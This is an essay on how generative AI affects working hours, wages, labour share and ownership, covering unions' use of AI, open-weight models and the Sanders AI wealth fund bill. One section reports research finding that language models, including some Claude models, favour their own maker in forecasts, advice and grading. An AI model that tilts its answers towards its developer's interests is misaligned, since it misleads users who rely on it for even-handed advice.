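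AI also makes it easier for employers to monitor staff. When the pandemic sent people home in 2020, many firms bought software to track their activity. Jiang and colleagues studied 65 occupations that can be done from home. Employees in occupations where AI monitoring works better went on to work about 2.2 hours a week more, again comparing occupations three quarters and a quarter of the way up the ranking. Self-employed people in the same occupations, who have no boss to monitor them, showed no such change. This is a clever test, but only about a tenth of those surveyed were self-employed, so a modest effect on them would be hard to detect.

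The remaining explanation is bargaining power. The income effect can shorten hours only if workers receive part of the gain, not if it all goes to employers or customers. Jiang and colleagues found that the increase in hours was 2.9 hours smaller where employers had the most trouble keeping skilled staff, a difference about as large as the average increase. The increase was only 0.75 hours smaller where many firms competed to hire the same kind of worker, and that result is statistically weak.

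By one of their two measures, hours also rose less in industries where firms faced little competition for customers. This complicates the case for using competition to spread the gains, because an employer that has to cut its prices may have less to share with staff. Workers could then get cheaper goods but have less free time.

Employees in more exposed occupations also rated their jobs slightly lower on the review site Glassdoor, but the difference was only 0.026 on a five-point scale, too small to mean much by itself. For the same increase in exposure, complaints about surveillance rose by 9 per cent, which fits the monitoring result better.

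### What happens to the saved time at work

In Humlum and Vestergaard's first paper, 80 per cent of chatbot users said they used the time they saved for other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took longer breaks or more leisure. In the updated paper, the share who used it for other tasks is 85 per cent. These are percentages of users rather than of the time saved, so someone who spent most of the saved time on another task and a little on a longer break could appear in both groups.

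AI created some of the other tasks. Someone has to check what a chatbot writes, fit the chatbot into the firm's systems and make rules for its use. About 35 per cent of the new AI-related tasks in the Danish survey involved checking quality or dealing with ethics and compliance. Teachers reported having to detect homework written by AI, and about a tenth of the teachers who had never used a chatbot said chatbots had given them more work.

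Very little of the gain reached workers' pay. In the 2025 paper, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that workers received 3 to 7 per cent of it in higher earnings. For someone who earns $50,000 a year, saving 2.8 per cent of working time is worth $1,400, so they would receive between $42 and $98. The main text of the 2026 version no longer gives this estimate, and a margin of error of 2 per cent is too wide to confirm it. But nearly 98 per cent of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

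AI users were more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change occupation because the new one pays better, so AI does not account for the whole difference. But it may have helped some of them do work they had little training for, and neither their old employer nor the AI company can easily take that gain away.

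The Danish data do not show whether employers profited from the extra tasks, because the firms' financial records stop in 2022. Employers probably gained if staff used the saved hour to serve more customers at the same wage, but nobody gained if staff spent it on reports that nobody reads.

Korean workers seem to have kept more of the time for themselves. Suh and Oh asked users how much time AI saved them and how much their output had changed. If people had used the saved time to produce more, those who saved the most time should have reported the largest increases in output. But there was almost no relationship between the two (a correlation of 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the saved time as leisure during the working day, through longer breaks or a slower pace.

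The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because people were guessing at both numbers and random errors in the guesses would hide a real relationship. Suh and Oh's direct estimate of leisure is also smaller than their conclusion implies. The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, whereas a saving of 3.8 per cent is about an hour and a half. Leisure at work therefore accounts for only about a third of the saved time. Users may have used some of the rest to leave earlier or to do tasks that did not count as output. Users who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even after Suh and Oh allowed for changes in output. A saving of 10 per cent went with a rise in satisfaction of about 0.4 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

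An employee can keep this kind of free time only while the employer does not notice it or does not mind. Someone who finishes a day's work in six hours gains two hours if the boss still thinks the work takes eight. Once the employer learns from monitoring software or a keen colleague that six is enough, it can raise the target. Ye described the same process without monitoring, in which staff did more because AI let them and everyone gradually came to expect the extra effort. Free time may last longer in jobs where output is hard to count, or where staff could easily leave for a more relaxed employer. A worker can enforce a contract for a four-day week but has no similar claim to free time the employer hasn't noticed.

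### Time saved at home

Employers cannot claim the time AI saves people outside work. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that took up ChatGPT used it mainly alongside useful activities such as education, job hunting and research. Their total time on these activities, including time on ChatGPT, did not change. They spent far more time on leisure sites, whose share of their browsing rose by about 30 percentage points.

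Blank and colleagues conclude that AI frees up time for leisure, but their evidence is indirect. If time on useful sites did not fall, the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something the records leave out, such as television, phones, paid work or sleep. People who spend more time online normally spend some of the extra time on useful tasks. Since these households did not, Blank and colleagues infer that ChatGPT helped them finish such tasks faster. Using a model, they estimate the gain in efficiency at between 76 and 176 per cent. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* quotes Schubert's explanation that time online "becomes more attractive".

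The estimated rise in leisure browsing, to about four and a half times its previous level, is also hard to believe. People who adopt ChatGPT might have changed their habits anyway, so Blank and colleagues compared households according to how useful a chatbot would have been for the sites they visited in 2021. Households one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher on this scale were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT. To estimate the effect of adoption, the researchers in effect multiplied the resulting differences in browsing by 40, which also multiplied any error. In addition, the pandemic meant that many families were doing unusual amounts of schoolwork and job hunting at home in 2021.

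ChatGPT may well save households time, but the study gives stronger evidence about who uses it. Younger and richer households took it up much faster, and the gap was still widening at the end of 2024. If it does save time, that time has so far gone disproportionately to people who could already afford paid help.

### How the results can all be true

| Study | People and period | Measure of AI | Measure of time | Result |
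|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | US workers, 2022–2023 | How well AI suits their occupation | Diary of one day | 3.75 more hours of work a week in more exposed jobs |
| Ranganathan and Ye | One US technology firm, eight months | Use that they observed | Observation and interviews | Faster work, more tasks and longer days |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers, to December 2024 | Use that workers reported | Official records | No change in hours above 2% |
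| Suh and Oh | Korean workers, mid-2025 | Use that workers reported | Workers' estimates | Users save 3.8% of working time |
| Blank and colleagues | US households, 2021–2024 | Visits to ChatGPT | Home browsing records | More leisure browsing, no change in useful browsing |

A hypothetical accountant is paid for 40 hours a week, and AI saves her an hour and a half of that. She spends half an hour of the saved time on longer breaks and an hour on extra tasks. She also spends a quarter of an hour each weekday evening giving AI instructions. Official records still show 40 hours. Her time diary shows 41 hours and 15 minutes of work, because few people record a slow half-hour at their desk as leisure. In a survey, she says that AI saves her nearly 4 per cent of her time. All three figures are accurate, and her employer gets more work from her for the same pay.

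Exposure to AI also differs from use. Jiang and colleagues count everyone in an occupation exposed to AI, including people who never use it. Their result therefore includes any pressure that AI puts on non-users, but also the effects of anything else that happened to those occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard compare users with non-users in the same occupation, which would miss much of that pressure but also exclude many of the unrelated effects. Their Danish evidence is the most reliable on the narrower question of how people's hours change when they start using a chatbot.

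Danish workers also have much stronger unions than American ones, so if bargaining power limits the increase in hours, the increase should be smaller in Denmark. But those unions had not yet won shorter hours for Danish AI users either. A saving of an hour a week may be too small, and too uneven across the staff, to negotiate over.

Most of this research predates the AI agents now in use. The American diaries end in 2023, the Danish records and the browsing data end in 2024, and the Korean survey took place in mid-2025. These sources mainly cover chatbots, which help with one request at a time while the user waits. Only Ranganathan and Ye report people running several agents at once. An agent can carry out a whole task while its user does something else, so it could save far more time than a chatbot and also do more to replace the user. The small effects in these studies are therefore poor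 evidence of how agents are affecting work in 2026.

### Jobs and layoffs

AI could reduce work by eliminating jobs instead of shortening working hours. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen sharply since 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar pattern in Denmark, where the share of early-career workers fell about 0.6 percentage points from roughly 8 per cent between October 2022 and December 2024.

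They could also see which workplaces encouraged chatbots, and those workplaces did not cut early-career jobs any faster than the others. Even on the least favourable reading of the data, these workplaces could account for only about 0.14 of the 0.6 points. Some firms may have stopped hiring young people because they expected AI to do the work later, and this comparison would miss them. But other causes are also plausible. Morgan Frank and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper, *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT*, that the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have started it.

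Employers' explanations for layoffs are a weak guide to how many jobs AI has replaced. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons American companies give when they announce job cuts. In 2025, companies blamed AI for about 55,000 of 1.2 million job cuts. A company might blame AI because it sounds better than admitting to weak sales, or avoid mentioning it for fear of bad publicity. The count also excludes firms that hire fewer people without announcing cuts.

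National figures are more recent, but they cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes. According to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026), American employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026, and the number of jobs fell in November. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter. This is what one would expect if AI let firms produce more without hiring more people.

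There could also be other reasons for this. Quarterly productivity figures vary a lot, and the first estimate for the year to the third quarter, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was well below the 3 per cent or so that the United States averaged between 1947 and 1973. The Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI as one possible cause of the recent gains, alongside better use of existing staff. Lower immigration would also slow job growth. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks the gains so far predate AI.

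### The labour share in 2026

American workers' share of income in the business sector outside farming was 53.8 per cent at the end of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share for the whole business sector fell again in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9 per cent, according to FRED's *Business Sector* (2026).

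A broader measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income produced in the country, including income from housing and government. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of that income.

Most of the long decline in workers' share of income happened before generative AI could have caused it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share in the business sector outside farming peaked at 66.2 per cent in 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. At least 9 of the 13 points lost since the peak had gone before ChatGPT appeared. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income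 falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online attributes the decline partly to weaker unions and globalisation. Economists still disagree about the causes, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

AI may have contributed to the latest fall in labour's share of income without replacing any workers. The profits of companies that supply AI count as income from capital, so a boom in chip sales lowers labour's share even if nobody's pay changes. Nvidia's recent quarterly profit of $65.3 billion equals about 0.8 per cent of American national income, which is roughly $8 trillion a quarter, though not all of the profit counts as American income.

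Lower prices did not make up for workers' falling share of income in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that hourly pay and benefits, adjusted for consumer prices, fell by 0.1 per cent over that year even though productivity rose. They had risen by 1.3 per cent during 2025. These figures leave out the value of free AI tools. The decline came mostly from a single quarter, when real pay fell at an annual rate of 3.1 per cent, and a burst of inflation can cause such a drop whether or not machines are replacing workers.

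## Can people use a company's AI for ends its owners do not share?

AI companies sell access to almost anyone for a few dollars a month, and they rarely ask about a customer's views on capitalism. An employer that pays for an AI system usually decides what happens to the time it saves, but a union or cooperative can buy the same system and make that decision itself.

### Unions, cooperatives and public bodies

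The Utility Workers Union of America uses AI to study its own records. Its executive vice president explains in the union's *AI on the Union Side* (2026) that the system turned years of grievance files, which record members' complaints against employers, into a searchable set of dates, contract clauses, supervisors and settlements. Officers can now see when one supervisor accounts for a jump in disciplinary cases, or when a company keeps misapplying the same clause, and raise it in the next negotiation. Small union branches, unlike large employers, usually can't pay lawyers and analysts to find such patterns.

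In Britain, representatives of the civil servants' union PCS use a chatbot to rehearse recruitment conversations. According to the TUC's *Augmenting union education with AI*, it runs on OpenAI's models under an agreement that nobody will use the union's data for training. In the United States, the National Domestic Workers Alliance launched a chatbot called Ask Aya in 2025. Bridgespan (2026) reports that it explains domestic workers' rights in several languages and helps them negotiate pay and draft contracts. Nannies and cleaners often deal with an employer alone, so the chatbot may help them more than it would help someone with a union representative at work.

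Public bodies use commercial models too. The British government built a tool called Consult, which sorts the public's replies to official consultations into themes. It first used the tool live in 2025, on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Ministers forecast that it could save 75,000 days of officials' work a year, worth £20 million.

Workers in a cooperative could decide for themselves to take the time AI saves as time off. In Hypha's *The Other AI*, a member of a worker-owned technology firm is wary of talk about efficiency, but finds it more interesting when workers decide what to do with the time saved. They could choose a four-day week, for example, or use the time for care.

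These cases show that organisations can use a company's AI for their own purposes, but not how much they gain. Most of the accounts come from the organisations themselves or their suppliers. The head of a British union that ran a training pilot with Google cites an estimate, in Google's *Community Union is bringing AI’s benefits to the nation’s workers*, that AI can save the average worker a day a week, while Danish chatbot users reported saving about an hour a week.

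### What the owner still controls

Tools built on commercial models depend on a supplier that can raise its prices, change its terms or refuse a customer. A socialist party can use a chatbot to translate documents or check a budget, but OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similar ban until 2025, when it narrowed the rule to deceptive campaigning and the targeting of voters. These rules apply to every party, but they leave a private company to decide what political work its product may be used for. A supplier can also cut off a whole class of customers at once, as Anthropic did in September 2025 when it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership.

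The owner also decides how to train a model and when to retire it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying customers after they protested. A union that had tested its grievance system on one model would have to test it again on the replacement.

Rival suppliers weaken this control. A union that keeps its records in its own database, and uses AI only to sort them, can switch suppliers fairly easily. Switching is much harder if the supplier also stores the records and runs the software that handles them.

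### Project Cybersyn

Socialists have run a planning system on capitalist firms' computers before. Salvador Allende became president of Chile in November 1970, and by the end of 1971 his government controlled more than 150 firms but had few people who knew how to run them together. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication, to managing companies. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), by the historian Eden Medina, describes what they built.

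Each factory would send a few figures a day to Santiago by telex, a network of machines that carried typed messages over telephone lines. The figures included output, stocks of materials and the number of absent workers. A mainframe computer compared each figure with its normal range and tried to tell a passing fluctuation from the start of a trend. If something looked wrong, the software alerted the factory first. The alert went to the next level of management only if the factory failed to fix the problem within a set time. Beer wanted to leave factories as much freedom as possible, whereas Soviet central planners set detailed targets for theirs.

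The state's mainframes came from two American companies, IBM and Burroughs. The London office of Arthur Andersen, an American accounting and consulting firm, wrote the first version of the software. Allende's government could use these companies' products without owning the companies or needing them to share his aims.

The telex network was the simplest part of the system and the most successful. In October 1972 truck owners opposed to the government went on strike and blocked roads. The government used the network, which carried about 2,000 messages a day, to find out where food, fuel and working trucks were. Participants later recalled that loyal drivers kept essential goods moving with about 200 trucks. The network helped the government survive the strike, but the strike ended only in November, after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

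The rest of Cybersyn never worked fully. By May 1973 it covered, at least in part, 27 per cent of state-run firms, and these earned half of the sector's revenue. Figures often reached managers too late to be useful. The team built a prototype control room, but the government never ran the economy from it. Beer had wanted workers to help model their own factories, but the engineers mostly talked to managers. Software also could not settle the conflict over who should own the factories, or replace the foreign credit that the United States had cut off. The armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973 and dismantled the project.

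Chile's politics therefore limited Cybersyn much more than its equipment suppliers did. The suppliers could withhold spare parts or new machines, but they could not stop a computer already in Santiago. An AI company that runs its customers' requests on computers it controls could cut off a similar project within hours.

### Free software

Users of free software have more protection. The American programmer Richard Stallman began writing a free operating system in 1983 because he thought people should be able to study, change and share the programs they depend on. His best-known licence gives them these rights and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same rights. A company can build on the program and sell it, but cannot take back existing copies.

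Capitalist firms now pay for much of the work on free software. The Linux Foundation reported in 2017 that paid developers did more than 80 per cent of the work on Linux, the free software at the core of most servers. Companies share the cost because they all need the software, then compete on the products and services they sell with it. IBM paid $34 billion in 2019 for Red Hat, whose main product was free software with support. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024) that rewriting the most widely used open-source programs once would cost about $4 billion, but that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every firm that uses them had to write its own.

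People can use a company's code for ends different from its own. In the Indian state of Kerala, where Communist-led coalitions have often governed, state schools teach on computers that run free software, including code that IBM and Google paid people to write. The precedent is encouraging, but training a frontier AI model takes a data centre, whereas writing software mainly takes people's time, and volunteers could start with a cheap computer.

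### What the companies tell their models to do

David Noble thought managers chose machines partly to take control away from workers. An AI company can build its purposes into a machine more easily, by training a model to favour some answers over others. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Anthropic's model, Claude, to be careful about harming the company's reputation or finances through its own actions. Otherwise, they don't want it to "privilege Anthropic's interests" when it helps customers. They also want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and they ask it to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. A business that builds on Claude can switch off the default balanced answers, for example for debate practice. A union's training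 tool could presumably argue only the union's side.

Askell and colleagues also tell Claude never to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy, and to refuse lesser abuses of power even if Anthropic asks. They count building better products as a fair way to gain power, along with winning elections. A company that came to own most of the economy by selling better AI might therefore count as legitimate, although this is the concentration of power that socialists fear most. But they add that power should answer to courts, elections and a free press, and that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations, and they name AI that serves "some narrow class of people" as a leading risk. The document is liberal rather than socialist, and it leaves the final say over correcting Claude with Anthropic's official decision-makers.

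OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the developers' limits. This suits people whose aims differ from OpenAI's but stay within its boundaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage warning that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" would undermine human agency. A model that followed this passage would not promote or obstruct socialism on its own initiative.

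The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, but barred models from making revenue for OpenAI an aim of their own. By default, models were to take an objective point of view. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar", with its red lines unchanged. These forbid using the models to manipulate people on a large scale or erode participation in civic life, so they protect democratic politics more clearly than they limit economic power. OpenAI writes the rules itself but publishes them, and in *Our approach to the Model Spec* it says it wants the transition to advanced AI to be "democratically legible".

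### Do the models favour their makers?

A company's published intentions are weak evidence of how its model behaves. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years, changing only which company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models gave similar probabilities for all the companies, and Google's Gemini gave a slightly higher one when it was Google.

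This could reasonably be read as a question about the particular company, so the researchers also showed models a tweet that only tagged a company and asked whether any company would reach human-level AI using language models. Two recent Claude models still gave more optimistic answers when the tweet tagged Anthropic. Claude models also described research on job satisfaction as more favourable to changing jobs when the user would be joining Anthropic than when the user would be leaving it.

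These results conflict with Anthropic's stated aim, though many of the effects were small. Betley and colleagues also developed most of their tests on Claude, so they expect the comparison to make Claude look worse than it should. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models prefer whichever company they are told they belong to, even an invented one called Ramp AI, so the bias may not come from deliberate training for loyalty. In one test, Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers labelled with the names of different AI models. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude's agent, but not in OpenAI's. A council choosing between AI suppliers should still not ask one of their models to score the bids.

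### Which way do the models lean?

On wider political questions, most models seem to lean left. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models mentioned, put first and developed at length when they answered in their own words. It classed all eight as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play to score eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged about −8, but its answers varied too much for that to count as a clear lean.

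Such scores depend on the test. *PoliticsBench* used only 20 scenarios, and "liberal" in the American sense covers abortion as well as taxes. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also found that larger models leaned towards the libertarian left, but cautions that this does not prove that every model has stable political preferences. Some weaker models may respond more to a question's format than to its content.

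Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested economics more directly in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*. They collected findings from leading journals on questions where supporters of state intervention and of free markets would have predicted different results, such as how a minimum wage affects hiring. They asked 20 models which way each effect went. On the 878 findings that matched one side's prediction, 17 of the models were more accurate when the interventionists had been right. The average gap was about 10 percentage points, with a gap of 20 points in healthcare and 1 point in trade. Two recent Claude models were slightly more accurate when the free-market side had been right.

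Part of this gap could arise without any ideology. The interventionist prediction was correct for 58 per cent of these findings, and when the models chose one side's prediction, they chose the interventionist one 59.5 per cent of the time. Someone unsure of an answer would sensibly guess the more common one, and so score better on the questions where it is correct. Lee and colleagues also used language models to decide what each side would predict, although two economists who checked a sample accepted more than 90 per cent of the labels.

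These measurements give little support to the fear that companies have trained their models to defend free markets. They don't show that the models are anti-capitalist either, because favouring regulation or welfare spending is compatible with private ownership. A union would find it more useful to know whether a model gives unions as much help as employers in the same dispute, but none of these four studies tested that.

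### Running a model without its maker

A company gives up several powers over a model when it makes the model open-weight. Once a union has downloaded the parameters, the company cannot withdraw the union's copy or read the union's files. Licences vary. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 with almost no conditions, whereas Meta's licence for its Llama models requires the very largest companies to ask permission.

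Users can also change a downloaded model's politics. DeepSeek's R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version that it had trained further to answer questions about them. A labour movement with skilled engineers could similarly retrain a model it found too friendly to employers.

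It would still need computers whose chips have enough memory to hold all of the model's parameters. Engineers can store each parameter in 16 bits, or in 4 bits with some loss of quality.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | One data-centre chip |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with eight data-centre chips |

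Some of the strongest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters. If an eight-chip server to run one costs $300,000 and uses 10 kilowatts, a year's electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $13,000. A union with 1,000 staff would spend $300,000 each year on subscriptions at $25 a month per person. A large organisation could therefore afford to run its own model, though it would also have to pay engineers. Most of the money would go to chip makers such as Nvidia instead of an AI company. The union would still rely on another developer to train the next model, and that developer may decide not to release it.

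### Models built with public money

Switzerland has gone further and trained its own model, Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. Unlike most makers of open-weight models, they published the training data and methods as well as the parameters.

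Its developers estimate that training the larger version would take about 90 days on 4,096 Nvidia chips and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 1,100 Swiss households use in a year. The nearly 9 million chip-hours would cost about $27 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, not including salaries and failed experiments. A rich country can easily afford this, and so could a group of large unions.

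Apertus was well behind the most capable models. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, its larger version roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1, which was already a year old, but it was weaker at mathematics and programming. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, with about 75 times as much computing as was used for Apertus. A model at the level of Apertus can help sort grievance files or translate a leaflet, but it is much less able to do a day's skilled work by itself, the ability that might greatly reduce the need for labour.

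The gap matters less for narrow tasks. Subvert's *Reflections from the Platform Cooperativism Conference in Istanbul* describes Transkribus, an AI service that reads handwritten historical documents. It grew out of research funded by the European Commission, and 237 members in 35 countries now own it together. It has more than 300,000 registered users and has processed over 100 million pages. Its members did not have to build a general-purpose model to own the whole service.

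### Is dependence itself the problem?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the question to ask is whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. A few companies control the computing, data and skilled staff that AI needs, and apparent challengers rely on them for money and computing, as Anthropic does on Amazon and Google. Cloud companies add AI to software that customers already use, then raise the price. The institute also argues that powerful organisations mostly use AI on other people, in hiring, policing or immigration enforcement, and that those people cannot opt out. A union's use of a chatbot does not change who controls AI or how powerful organisations use it.

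Its claim that AI had no profitable uses and none in sight is out of date, since Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. But its argument about dependence does not require the companies to be failing and, if anything, is stronger when they are rich.

Defenders of using the tools can reply that people benefit from a product without owning the firm that makes it. A cooperative bakery can buy its oven from a capitalist manufacturer and still share its earnings among the bakers. If a chatbot helps a cleaner get a better contract, she is better off now, and her refusal to use it would barely affect the AI industry. The $300,000 that the union in the earlier example spends on subscriptions is about 1/270,000 of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of October 2026. If the union gave up AI on principle, the employers it negotiates with would still use it.

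The oven comparison works only if the buyer can keep the product or easily replace its supplier. The bakery owns its oven, but most users of frontier AI rent it. This is a modest risk for a union that uses AI to sort its files, because the union could switch to another company or run a weaker model itself. The AI Now Institute's argument applies more strongly to a government that lets one company's AI run its benefits system. The government could not stop paying benefits while it looked for another supplier, so the company could demand almost any price. But a government also has more ways to avoid the problem, since it can include a right to switch in its contracts and pay for a public alternative before it needs one.

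## Could taxes, public ownership or company charters spread the gains?

Customers who pay for a company's AI get no share of the company's profits. Governments could claim a share for everyone by taxing AI companies or taking stakes in them, and the companies could promise to give some of their profits away. These proposals differ as much in the control they offer as in the money they would provide.

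### The Sanders bill

In June 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns finance public spending or payments to residents. Under the bill, large AI companies would pay a 50 per cent tax to the fund in shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. The company would pay no cash, but its existing owners would then hold only half of it.

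The tax would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them. Alphabet, for example, could no longer own both its AI laboratory and its advertising business.

Sanders describes the tax as one-time, but the bill also taxes shares that a company issues later, including those it gives to staff. Suppose the fund and private owners each hold half of a company worth $200 billion, and the company raises $20 billion from new investors. It must give the fund one free share for every share it sells them. The fund's holding rises from $100 billion to $110 billion, while the earlier private owners' holding falls to $90 billion. Each dollar raised costs those owners 50 cents, so they would have a strong reason to want the company to borrow instead or expand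 more slowly.

Taking shares avoids a common problem with taxing wealth. If owners pay in money, someone has to decide what a private company is worth, and the owners will argue for a low figure. The government can take half of a company's shares without valuing it. Under the bill, the Treasury would need a valuation only to set the yearly payout, and for unlisted companies it could use the price in the latest share sale.

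### What the fund would pay

The press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion at current share prices. The bill would let Congress spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. A more cautious 4 per cent would be about $820 each.

For a worker earning $20 an hour, $1,030 is about 51 hours' pay, enough to work about one hour less each week for a year. To pay everyone $20,000 a year, the fund would have to be about 19 times as large.

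Even the $1,030 is doubtful in the early years. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. That is more than two and a half times Nvidia's profit at its latest quarterly rate, and most AI companies would rather spend their cash on data centres.

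The $7 trillion estimate also depends on what investors will pay for companies run for profit. Under the bill, the fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency, even when this costs shareholders money. The shares would probably lose value once such a law passed. Sanders's office says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. But residents would still receive smaller payments, although the government would have paid nothing for its shares.

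The bill went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed it as in committee in August. Roll Call thinks it unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### Norway and Alaska

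Sanders cites Norway's and Alaska's sovereign wealth funds as precedents. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) gives the size of Norway's fund, and the official summary of the Sanders bill gives the size of Alaska's.

| | Norway | Alaska | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Oil and gas revenue | Oil revenue | Shares taken from AI companies |
| Size | Over $2 trillion | $89 billion | $7 trillion (estimate) |
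| Size per resident | Over $390,000 | About $120,000 | About $20,600 |
| What it owns | Shares in thousands of companies abroad, and other assets | A wide mix of assets | Half of each large AI company |
| Use of the returns | Public spending | Public spending and a yearly cheque | Whatever Congress decides |

Norway uses its oil money to buy into many industries, so Norwegians depend less on oil. Sanders's fund would instead tie a public income to a single industry. That makes it a risky way to save, but it makes more sense as insurance, because it would pay the most if AI companies ended up with income that workers now earn.

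Alaska's cheques have varied widely. Sanders's bill lists them as $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska also draws about 5 per cent of its fund each year, but by 2025 the state legislature was spending most of that on public services. The bill leaves the same choice to Congress, so nobody would be entitled to $1,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend did not reduce the share of people with jobs, though more people worked part-time, as one would expect if some used the money to take a little more free time.

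In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy reports an objection to the comparison from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. DeHaven points out that Norway and Alaska filled their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained it on books, code and conversations that millions of people produced. That is a good reason for the public to share in the profits, but it does not explain why the fund should pay only Americans when people all over the world wrote the training data.

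### What Trump and Altman have proposed

President Donald Trump has said he is interested in something similar. In June 2026 he told reporters that the government could make the public a partner in AI companies, and that "it would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his interest to a desire for profit rather than to populism. His government already owns shares in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms, including about a tenth of Intel. His vice president, JD Vance, has said Trump would rather give people a stake in AI companies than cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. DeHaven notes that Trump ordered officials in 2025 to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but only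 Congress can create one.

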